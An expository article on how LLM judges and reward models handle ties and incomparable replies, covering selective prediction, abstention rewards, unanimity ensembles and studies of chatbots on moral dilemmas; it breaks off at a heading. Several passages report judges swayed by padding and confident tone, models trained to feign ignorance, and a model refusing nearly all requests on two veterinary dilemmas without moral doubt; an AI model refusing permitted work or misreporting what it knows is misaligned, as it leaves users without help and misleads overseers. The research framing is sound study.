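The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices led to one that performed 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets, though the typical loss was smaller.

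An earlier experiment on toxic comments shows how the choice of judge can change. The existing data came from forced choices and merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the raters who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". The usual method picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whatever share they assumed. At 20%, Sonnet also best matched people's decisions about which comments to block, but at 30% it matched 55% of those decisions while Mistral Small matched 84%.

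Mistral Small's result rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share went from zero to 40%. Which judge was best depended on that share, which could not be determined from the forced choices.

### Ties that come from a coarse scale

Some ties have nothing to do with gaps in value. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored replies from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, so two replies to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. The reference scores, which served as the correct answers, tied on only 16% of pairs.

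Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs and asked the same model which reply was better, with a tie still allowed. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied but the reference scores favoured one reply. Direct comparison gave a decision on 97.9% of these pairs and was right on 78.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 66% where the reference gap was small to 94% where it was large. A developer who treated every tie in the separate scores as "no verdict" would have discarded many judgments the model could make.

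This test couldn't show whether the model also picked a winner too often, because the reference scores had a winner for each of those pairs. The study's other figures suggest that it did. About 520 pairs tied on both the separate scores and the reference scores. In direct comparison, the model declared so few ties overall that it must have picked a winner in at least 320 of those pairs. The reference scores also can't show that a pair is incomparable, because each reply has only a single score.

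*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how five small open models judged pairs of summaries that were almost equally good. A language model had written both summaries of each document, with the same content in different words. When asked for an immediate verdict, the judges almost never answered "Tie", although they could. They called a tie on 71% to 84% of pairs when they first had to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and on 82% to 94% when they also had to write down their evidence before scoring. Offering a tie is therefore not enough if the procedure leads judges to ignore it.

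The immediate verdicts were also easy to change. Tapwal and colleagues gave the judges misleading labels for who or what had written each summary, then revealed the true ones, and the judges changed their answers 76% to 85% of the time. Padding a summary with repetition, or giving it a more confident tone, raised its share of wins by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the judges assessed the four criteria first, they called more ties but were swayed even more by padding. Only the procedure that fixed the evidence in advance nearly removed both effects. The study reports no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

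Comparing two answers directly can reveal a judgment that a coarse scale hid, but it can also produce a verdict when there was no underlying judgment. The number of ties alone doesn't show which has happened.

### What training does with an arbitrary score

If a reward model scores one of two incomparable replies higher, training treats that gap in scores like any other. The standard method maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues state the exact solution, in which training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(gap/β).

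Suppose raters find the frank reply and the kind one incomparable, but 60% pick the kind one when forced to choose, perhaps because it is more pleasant to read. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, training multiplies the odds of the kind reply by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that gave each reply half the time before training would then give the kind one 98% of the time. The result would be the same if the raters had firm preferences that split 60 to 40 in favor of the kind reply.

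When people split evenly between two answers, a reward model should score them equally, but limited data can produce a gap between the scores. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models on the same collection of choices. For a prompt about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one reply listed several themes and the other reflected on poverty and homelessness. The gap between their scores averaged zero across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.36. For another prompt, both replies asked almost the same question about someone's running plans, and the gap averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

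A developer has to train with one reward model rather than the average of ten. If that model's gap is one standard deviation from zero, the exact solution multiplies the odds by about 37 for the *Oliver Twist* replies and 9 for the running replies. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, so the shifts would be smaller, but they would still favour one reply for no reason that the raters gave.

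Some developers instead generate several replies and send the one with the highest score. The size of the lead then doesn't matter, so 0.001 is as good as 5. Coarse scores may even do less harm here than fine ones when replies are incomparable. If a frank reply and a kind one tie and the system picks at random, some novelists get the frank reply and others get the kind one, whereas a finer score would give them all the same type of reply.

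The evidence that training exploits such gaps is only indirect. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy, warns that training can optimize it too far, and lists length bias as a known problem. Arbitrary picks could contribute to that bias if undecided raters lean towards longer replies, but so could a real preference for detail.

Landesberg adjusted the scores of five AI judges using the length of each reply, which broke ties. The selected replies were slightly better on average, capturing 2.6 percentage points more of the possible improvement over random selection. But agreement with the reference scores about which of two replies was better fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg attributes this drop to length breaking ties in ways that didn't reflect quality.

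Neither Landesberg nor Tapwal and colleagues trained a language model on the verdicts they studied. To test the effect directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same pairs of replies, using forced choices for one copy and response sets for the other. They would then give both copies new prompts for which raters had judged it equally reasonable to prefer a frank reply or a kind one. If the copy trained on forced choices nearly always gave the kind reply while the other gave a mixture, training would have turned the raters' way of breaking ties into one of the AI's values.

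## How could a reward model decide when to abstain?

A reward model that gives each reply a single score will rank every pair of replies, however good its training data. To withhold a verdict, it needs a rule for when to rely on its scores. Engineers have studied such rules, known as selective prediction, since the 1950s, mostly for tasks with a known right answer, such as labelling photographs.

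### When is an answer worth giving?

In selective prediction, a system consists of two functions. A predictor f gives an answer for every input x. A selection function g equals 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measure such a system by its coverage and its selective risk:

coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of [error of f on x × g(x)] / coverage

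If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 4 of those 80 wrong, its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk is 4/80, or 0.05.

Lower coverage usually brings lower risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. The error rate was 6.79% at full coverage, 2.43% at 90% and 0.32% at 70%. They trained the predictor and the selection function together, but an ordinary network that abstained when its confidence was low came close, with error rates of 2.89% at 90% coverage and 0.42% at 70%. When they set a confidence threshold on the training photographs to give 75% coverage, it gave only 64% on new ones. Setting the threshold on fresh examples, which don't need labels, fixes this.

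The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where the threshold should be. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the system's best answer has a chance p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, which means

p ≥ 1 − c.

If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of 0.2, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. With three possible verdicts (better, worse or equal), the most likely one always has at least a one-third chance of being right, so abstaining never helps if its penalty is two thirds or more.

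The same reasoning works for training by reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. An answer then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is at least 0 when

p ≥ k/(1 + k).

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and abstaining scores 0. For k = 3, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. At 70%, the expected score from answering is 0.7 − 3(0.3) = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 3(0.2) = 0.2, so it should answer. This is Chow's rule with c = 1/(1 + k), because abstaining scores 1 less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + k less.

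### Do models respond to the penalty?

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in a prompt has had little effect on how often models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school maths, medicine and advanced science. They told the models the penalty, which ranged from 1 to 100, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, almost regardless of the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while one that never answers gets 0. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, and newer ones may do better.

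Training on the penalty worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles. With no penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. On difficult maths problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased its abstentions from almost none to 34%. But the researchers had to train a separate model for each penalty. When they trained one model to read the penalty in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points.

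Too high a penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to claim ignorance of things it knows. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict that this happens when the penalty k exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate before this training. Above that limit, p is lower than the threshold k/(1 + k), so answering loses points on average. Their model solved 70% of the grade-school maths problems it tried, which puts the limit at about 2.3. In two training runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering almost nothing. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering even though the penalty was above the limit. They attribute such cases to practice raising the success rate, and with it the limit, before the model gives up answering.

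Many developers reward a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5 on every question. Their alternative gives abstaining more credit on questions where most of the model's attempts fail, and less where most succeed. It made abstention more accurate on only 17 of 31 datasets.

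Leaving abstention out of training may be simpler. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to answer factual questions correctly, then withheld any answer whose estimated confidence was too low. They compared this with TruthRL, which uses the 1, 0, −1 reward. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the confidence threshold gave an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average.

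Zhang and colleagues also found that about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. A good confidence threshold on the original model did equally well, so training had mainly improved TruthRL's answers rather than its judgment about when to abstain. A developer can also move a threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining barely changed its coverage. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the reward had a large effect on puzzles and maths, but the TruthRL result suggests that developers can't count on the reward alone to control how often a model abstains.

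These experiments all graded answers against a reference, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used an AI judge with no answer key. Even when "I don't know" earned a credit of 0.85, one model abstained on only 17% of questions and got 33% wrong, because the lenient judge kept rewarding wrong answers. With a stricter cut-off for the judge, wrong answers fell to 4%, but the model abstained on 63% of questions and its right answers fell from 50% to 33%. In this kind of training, p is the chance that the grader will accept an answer, which may be far from the chance that the answer is right. Questions of value have no answer key, so the grader is always a person or another model.

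### Ambiguous pairs and unfamiliar ones

A system can lack a reliable answer because the input is ambiguous or unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstention in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. A reward model faces ambiguity when raters split evenly between two replies, and novelty when it has to compare two poems in a language missing from its training data.

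More examples help with unfamiliar inputs but often don't help with ambiguous ones. If raters split evenly over the frank reply A and the kind reply B, asking a thousand more of them would only confirm the split. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a model may also be too simple for the pattern in its data, like a straight line fitted to a curve, and more data won't fix that either. A reward model that gives each reply a single score has this problem with the replies to the novelist, because no set of scores matches how often raters choose each one.

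Ambiguity and unfamiliarity also need different detectors. A near-even predicted split between two replies can reveal ambiguity, but a reward model may predict a lopsided split on an unfamiliar pair just because it is extrapolating. A novelty detector can identify unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far they lie from the training examples.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to decide when to consult a slower and more expensive AI judge. Its reward model compares two replies and produces an estimate of how much better one is, along with a measure of the pair's distance from the training data. The system uses the estimate unless that distance exceeds a threshold, in which case it sends the pair to the judge, which can favour either reply or call a tie.

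Sending uncertain cases to a judge can help a lot because reward models do badly on some unfamiliar material. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style can distract from small differences in content, a leading reward model picked the better reply only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, was right 78.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy fell as its measured uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge gave better results than sending the same number at random, both in predicting preferences and in training a language model.

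Xu and colleagues chose not to send a pair to the judge just because raters disagree about it, since they expect a stronger judge to add little in such cases. If the training data contain many pairs like A and B, the reward model will therefore score such a pair itself, with a small difference between the two scores. The system sends the judge pairs that its training data don't cover well enough, but it never returns "no verdict".

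*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It measures a judge's confidence by the probability of its most likely verdict, and escalates the comparison to a stronger judge when that probability is too low. This rule will also escalate ambiguous pairs. The stronger judge may then pick a winner between two incomparable replies, and the extra effort will make the verdict look better founded than it is. The study also shows each AI judge 1,850 pairs in both orders. This check is useful because a verdict that changes with the order reveals a fault in the judge rather than a conflict between values.

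### Leaving some pairs unranked

A system that ranks many items may be sure of most of the order but not all of it. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a complete ranking, such as a list of job candidates, and selects which pairs to leave to an expert. The developer sets the share of pairs the system decides itself (the coverage), for example 80%, instead of Chow's cost c, which is hard to estimate in practice.

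For each pair, the system estimates the probabilities that the first item is better, that the second is better and that they tie. The estimated risk is 1 minus the largest of these. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, for any required coverage (the share of pairs that get a verdict), the best policy is to abstain on the pairs with the highest true risk. On four collections of search results, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose as coverage fell from 99% to 70%, while abstaining at random made no difference. The choice of risk measure mattered, as entropy, a common measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, sometimes did worse than random abstention.

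When a system drops the doubtful comparisons from a ranking, the remaining verdicts can form a partial order. Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier work by Weiwei Cheng and others on systems that output partial orders directly. The verdicts must be transitive, so if a system ranks X above Y and Y above Z but abstains on X and Z, its output isn't a partial order until it adds the verdict that X is above Z. A system that ranks two items whenever their scores differ by more than a fixed amount never has this problem, because the difference between X and Z is larger than either of the others. But it treats close scores as a tie band does, and no tie band can represent the replies to the novelist.

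A system that can also predict ties may abstain in unexpected cases. One example is a system that uses the version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, with θ = 5, and answers only when one of the three verdicts has a probability of at least 60%.

| Difference in score | Likeliest verdict | Its probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tie | 67% | Tie |
| 1.6 | First reply is better | 50% | Abstain |
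| 3 | First reply is better | 80% | First reply is better |

The system abstains when it can't distinguish a tie from a win. If A and B are incomparable and raters choose each equally often, their scores will be the same, and the system will classify them as equal with more confidence than it has about pairs whose scores differ moderately.

### What if none of the verdicts is right?

Chow's rule, the abstention rewards and the ranking method all measure errors against a right answer, such as a search result's relevance label or a maths problem's solution. If replies A and B are incomparable, it is false that A is better, that B is better, and that they are equally good. A system that correctly identified them as incomparable would give each of these verdicts a probability of zero, and would abstain whenever the penalty for abstaining was smaller than the penalty for an error. But a reward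 model trained on forced choices estimates which reply a rater will pick, not whether a verdict is true.

That estimate can mislead in both directions. Suppose raters find A and B incomparable, but when forced to choose, 95% pick B because it is more pleasant to read. The reward model will give B a probability of 95%, and under Chow's rule it will pick B whenever the penalty for abstaining is above 0.05. If the raters split evenly instead, it will abstain, but it would also abstain if one reply were better and the raters knew too little to tell which. The reward model's confidence measures how predictable the raters' choices are, and they can be predictable even when the replies are incomparable.

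Developers can avoid this problem when something other than a preference settles whether to abstain. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) concerns systems that answer legal questions from documents. In its training data, a reply that abstains ranks above one that attempts an answer when the documents don't contain the answer, so the documents determine when abstaining is right. The reward model learns to give a high score to another system's abstention, but it doesn't abstain itself. Excluding ties left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons in its training data.

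Logic can also supply the label, by showing whether a set of stated preferences settles a question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on questions where the preferences may not be enough. If someone prefers tea to coffee and tea to water, for example, that doesn't show whether they prefer coffee to water. The models tended to fill such gaps with their own assumptions, such as by completing a partial list in alphabetical order. Giving them an explicit option to answer "uncertain" solved the problem in only some settings.

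No document or proof shows that the novelist's two replies are incomparable when both honesty and kindness matter. Labeling them incomparable would itself be a value judgment, and someone would have to make that judgment for enough pairs to train the reward model.

### Making several reward models agree

Developers could instead build the acceptable trade-offs into the system and let it determine which pairs are incomparable. Wang proposes using an ensemble of reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently and combining their results with the unanimity rule.

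Three models with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on honesty show how this works. The table gives the difference between two replies' scores under each model.

| Comparison | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | Average | Result under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | no verdict |
| A+ minus B | −1.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | no verdict |
| A+ minus A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A+ is better |
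| C minus B | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | C is better |

Engineers usually combine models by averaging them or taking a vote, which makes predictions more accurate when the models are all estimating the same thing. Here, averaging hides the models' disagreement about A+ and B. The average scores A and B equally and puts A+ half a point above both, even though all three models score A+ above A, while the model with a weight of 0.3 scores A+ well below B. Averaging gives the same results as using the middle model alone. A majority vote also puts A+ above B, by two to one.

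The system has to check whether the models score the same reply higher, not how much their scores vary. The difference between C and B varies by 2.8 points across the models, almost as much as the 3.2 points for A and B, but C is always ahead. The scores of single replies are even less informative. A's score ranges from 4.5 to 6.5, though the models agree perfectly on how it compares with A+. Xu and colleagues note that, with ordinary reward models, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so two models can give very different scores and still agree on every pair.

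#### One model per value

A developer could also train one model to score honesty and another to score kindness, and store the range of admissible weights separately. In this example, the results are the same as with Wang's ensemble. People can inspect the two scores and widen or narrow the range without retraining anything, but someone has to list the relevant values in advance and find a meaningful scale for each. The complete reward models in an ensemble can differ in ways that nobody has named, but this makes it harder to check whether each one represents an acceptable view.

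In both designs, a verdict of "equal" will be rare. Two replies with the same total under two different weights must have the same honesty score and the same kindness score, and trained models almost never produce exactly equal numbers. A working system would therefore need to treat numbers within a small tolerance of each other as equal.

#### How close can a confidence threshold come?

A model that predicts how raters will choose between two replies can partly imitate unanimity by giving a verdict only when it predicts that nearly all raters will agree. If the raters' weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, as before, all of them pick C over B, but only 81% pick A++ over B and 66% pick A+ over B. The model would then rank C above B and leave the other two pairs open, as unanimity does.

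Raters make mistakes, so the developer would have to set the threshold below 100%. At 80%, the system would rank A++ above B, although some admissible weights favour B. The method also relies on the raters' weights covering the admissible range. If they all used a weight of 0.6, the system would record complete agreement that A ranks above B.

### Why optimizing doesn't reveal incomparability

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimizers can't identify incomparable options. The simplest of these agents combine their objectives into a single number. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, scores each path by a weighted sum of its ratings for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and engineers tune the weights until the car drives well. Once the weights are fixed, either one of two paths scores better or they tie, so the software never treats them as incomparable.

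Other systems keep the objectives separate and compute a Pareto front, the set of options that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. In one of Wang's examples, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers and recorded the total deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distances the organs travelled under each. They discarded every policy that another one beat on some outcome and matched on the rest, then let policymakers choose from the remaining policies.

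Two options on a Pareto front can be incomparable or exactly equal, or one can be better than the other. In the novel example, B and C are both on the front because B is kinder (7 against 6) and C is more honest (10 against 4), yet C is better under every admissible weighting. If C were unavailable, A and B would both be on the front whether they were incomparable or, as they would be if the single correct weight were 0.5, exactly equal. The front doesn't distinguish these cases because it is constructed without information about how the values trade off.

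Wang's conclusion is right about these two methods, but it doesn't show that optimizers in general can't handle incomparability. His own remedy consists of several ordinary optimizers and a rule for comparing their results. A single score and a Pareto front both lack a range of acceptable weights, since a single score uses one weighting and a Pareto front in effect allows them all. More computing power won't supply the range, because somebody has to judge which trade-offs are reasonable. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested it, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

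### Conflicting values or faulty estimates?

Reward models can also disagree because they are inaccurate. Suppose the correct weight on honesty is 0.62, which makes A better than B by 0.96 points. Three reward models are meant to use this weight, but each estimates A's lead with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. Each model then has an 83% chance of ranking A above B. All three will rank the same reply higher about 58% of the time (0.83³ + 0.17³), so an ensemble that requires unanimity will return "no verdict" the other 42%. If we replace A with A+, the ensemble will still return "no verdict" 20% of the time. Random error alone can therefore produce results that pass the small-improvement test for incomparability.

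Random errors can be distinguished from conflict caused by the weights. Random errors cause more disagreement as the number of models grows. With ten models in this example, the ensemble would withhold its verdict 84% of the time. If the conflict comes from the weights, adding models with weights between 0.3 and 0.7 changes nothing, because the models at the two ends already disagree. Models with higher weights on honesty also favour A and models with lower weights favour B, a pattern that random errors don't produce.

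A developer could train several models at each weight, average those that share a weight, and have the system abstain unless the averages agree across weights. The averaging reduces random error, but extending it across weights would hide the conflict that the system is supposed to detect. This method doesn't help with errors that all the models share. If the raters mistook length for honesty, every model would overrate long replies, and the models would agree because of that shared error.

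*The Hard Part Is ∆* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) suggests asking of any conflict between values, "Would better measurement collapse this conflict?" Its framework repeats the comparison with better evidence and narrower estimates of uncertainty, and tests whether the scores track the values they stand for. If the conflict disappears, engineers should fix the measurements. If it persists, the system treats it as a real conflict of values and follows a written policy.

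This test works well on the version of the novel example in which reply A contains an unchecked claim. If the claim is false, A's honesty score is 4. B is then as honest as A and kinder, so it wins under every admissible weighting and the conflict disappears. If the claim is true, A's score is 8 and the conflict remains.

A conflict can also persist because the available measurements are still too poor. When the system is unsure how to classify a conflict, Hughes and Nguyen have it assume a real conflict of values and record the uncertainty. This is cautious, but some of the conflicts classified this way will be undetected measurement problems. They also propose treating options as incomparable when small changes in the weights reverse the choice, but that would include pairs that are equal or nearly equal. If the correct weight is 0.5, A and B are equal, and moving the weight slightly in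 either direction produces a winner. The small-improvement test would show that A and B aren't incomparable, because A+ would beat B at the correct weight. Hughes and Nguyen offer a small benchmark for checking whether a system follows their procedure, but they haven't compared the system's classifications with people's moral judgments.

A reward model can't distinguish incomparability from ignorance of a moral truth through better measurement or a larger ensemble. Measurement can establish how honest and how kind each reply is, but not whether one weight between 0.3 and 0.7 is correct. Wang contrasts his ensemble with robust optimization, a method for making choices that hold up across a range of uncertain quantities. Robust optimization uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that a correct set exists, while the ensemble uses separate, precise weightings and assumes that no correct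 set exists. The scores for A and B can't be used to determine which assumption is true, because neither reply leads across the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 or at all three of the separate weights. Whether that means "nobody knows" or "neither is better" depends on what the developers believed about the weights when they built the system.

### Who gets fewer or worse verdicts?

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* that abstention may reduce errors only for majority groups. They cite a study by Jones and others in which abstaining improved overall accuracy but harmed some groups.

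Suppose a reward model judges 900 pairs of replies for a majority group and gets 90 wrong, and judges 100 pairs for a minority group and gets 30 wrong. Its confidence scores are informative for the majority but too high for the minority, on whom it has little data. The developer has it abstain on the 100 pairs with the lowest confidence. All of these come from the majority, and the model had judged 60 of them incorrectly.

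| Group | Coverage | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 89% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Minority | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 90% | 12% | 6.7% |

The overall error rate falls by almost half, but the minority gains nothing. A novelty detector could create the opposite imbalance by flagging many of the minority's pairs as unfamiliar, which would give those users fewer verdicts than everyone else.

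Lenders and colleagues propose a classifier that also checks its decisions for unfairness. It looks for groups that receive worse predictions than otherwise similar people. For example, it might predict low incomes more often for Black people with a master's degree. It then compares the person being classified with the most similar people in the data. If a prediction seems unfair but the classifier is confident in it, the classifier abstains and gives a human reviewer the reason. If the prediction seems unfair and the classifier is uncertain, it reverses the prediction. Reversal works only when there are two possible answers and one of them is right. If a reward model preferred one of two incomparable replies, reversing its verdict would produce another false verdict.

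The range of admissible weights can be unfair too. A reply with scores of (9.7, 4.7) beats B under every honesty weight from 0.3 to 0.7, but a community that gives honesty a weight of 0.25 would prefer B. If the developers set the range without consulting that community, its members will get a unanimous verdict from the ensemble that they reject. Extending the range to 0.25 would leave this pair without a verdict, and each further extension would lower coverage for everybody.

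## Do current language models abstain on moral questions?

Researchers have tried most rules for abstaining only on small models or narrow tasks, but people already ask general-purpose chatbots moral questions. A chatbot could decline to choose, call both options reasonable or ask for more information. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that chatbots seldom do any of these when a question offers two options, and that when they do refuse, it is often for reasons other than moral doubt.

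### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked nine language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The prompt said that the operation almost always succeeds and that a patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. The patients could differ in age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption before diagnosis. The 14 pairs came from an earlier study with human participants. Nine pairs differed in only one respect, and the other five involved a trade-off, such as a 32-year-old with two dependants against an 18-year-old with none. Each model received the full set 60 times.

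People went against the majority choice in 17.31% of their responses. The models went against their own usual choice much less often, ranging from 0.24% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The human figure measures disagreement among many people, each of whom may have felt certain, while the models' figures measure how often one system changes its answer. A single person who faced the same pairs 60 times might be as consistent as a model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating a model as a population. Anyone who relies on one model will query it repeatedly, and a view held by about one person in six would then almost disappear from the advice.

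Consistency doesn't show that a model has a settled view, either. When the researchers described patient B first, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to the other patient in five of the 14 pairs. Across all the models, nearly all such switches were in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested for indecision directly by adding a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it often, and at similar rates across the pairs. Most models hardly ever chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than any other model, did so far less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose the third option, though the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini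 2.0 Flash.

Choosing the coin is not quite the same as reaching no verdict. People may toss it because they see the patients as equal, can't rank them, or think both deserve the same chance of living. The last reason might help explain why people tossed the coin about as often when the patients differed in one way as when they differed in several.

Some models may have had little reason to be undecided, because a single attribute determined their rankings. In a test with eight patient profiles, both DeepSeek models ranked every younger patient above every older one. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker. People also generally prioritize age over drinking, but they might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. In terms of the novel example, these models behave as though only one extreme weighting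 were admissible.

#### Can training add indecision?

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. In one version, people could flip a coin instead of picking a patient. No model chose the coin before this training. Afterwards, all four predicted people's decisions better (Qwen-3-14B rose from 45% to 66%) and chose the coin in a substantial share of cases. But more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed.

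Part of the trouble may be that the models had to predict a decision without knowing whose it was. A small neural network fitted to 20 of one person's decisions predicted that person's other 20 with 76% accuracy, with the coin as an option. So people's choices follow personal patterns that a small sample can reveal. But large models given the same 20 examples in their prompts were only 43% to 54% accurate.

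The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Later studies cover newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but address different questions.

### Neutral as a writer, decisive as a judge

Whether a model takes sides also depends on the task it is given. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, each with two defensible answers. Examples include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, whether parallel universes exist, and whether doctors should carry out a procedure that paralyses one patient to save four others from paralysis. Where data on human answers existed, they generally kept a question only if no answer had won more than 70% of the votes.

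Five models then took several roles. As writers, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they read a short answer for each side and either compared the two, where they could call a tie, or scored each from 0 to 10, with equal scores counting as a tie. In debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or called a tie. The table gives the share of neutral results for three of the models.

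| Model | Questions | Writing an answer | Comparing two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Public controversies | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Moral dilemmas | 40% | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Public controversies | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Moral dilemmas | 84% | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Public controversies | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
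| Llama 3.1 70B | Moral dilemmas | 47% | 0.8% | 29% | 5% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku treated nine out of ten public controversies as debatable when it wrote about them, but when it compared two answers to the same questions, it almost never rated them as tied.

A judge that picks the better of two answers hasn't necessarily taken a side on the moral question, because it was told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one answer can be better argued even if the question is open. These choices would do little harm if they favored either side at random, but Radharapu and colleagues noticed leanings. The models often used utilitarian reasoning in moral dilemmas, such as preferring to save more lives, and relied on constitutional precedent in American political disputes. Developers who used these judges in place of human raters would train such leanings into the next model, even if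 the judge would have told a user that the question was debatable.

The models' neutrality also depended partly on the prompt. When GPT-4o answered without an explicit neutral option, its share of neutral answers fell from 94% to 78% on public controversies and from 84% to 30% on moral dilemmas. People who ask a chatbot a moral question rarely tell it that "debatable" is an acceptable answer. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

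### Refusals that have nothing to do with doubt

The evidence suggests that the moral questions models refuse to answer are not mainly the hard ones, even though a refusal looks like abstention.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations, on 20 established moral dilemmas. Some models refused to answer two of the dilemmas, both veterinary. With its reasoning mode off or set to low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of the 480 requests to rate the options in these two dilemmas. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it refused none. Longer reasoning is very unlikely to explain the change, because the model used a median of seven tokens of that budget across the study. The dilemmas were the same and Huang collected the answers over the same period, so neither the dilemmas nor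 the date explains the difference. Refusals can also change over time, as Sonnet 4.6 had only begun to refuse these dilemmas between two rounds of data collection.

A few refusals in the same study do look like responses to the moral question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined 118 times to answer a moral question on a numerical scale but still discussed it, and 81 of those answers were about assisted suicide. A simple count of refusals would not distinguish these from the veterinary ones.

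#### Hiding a label

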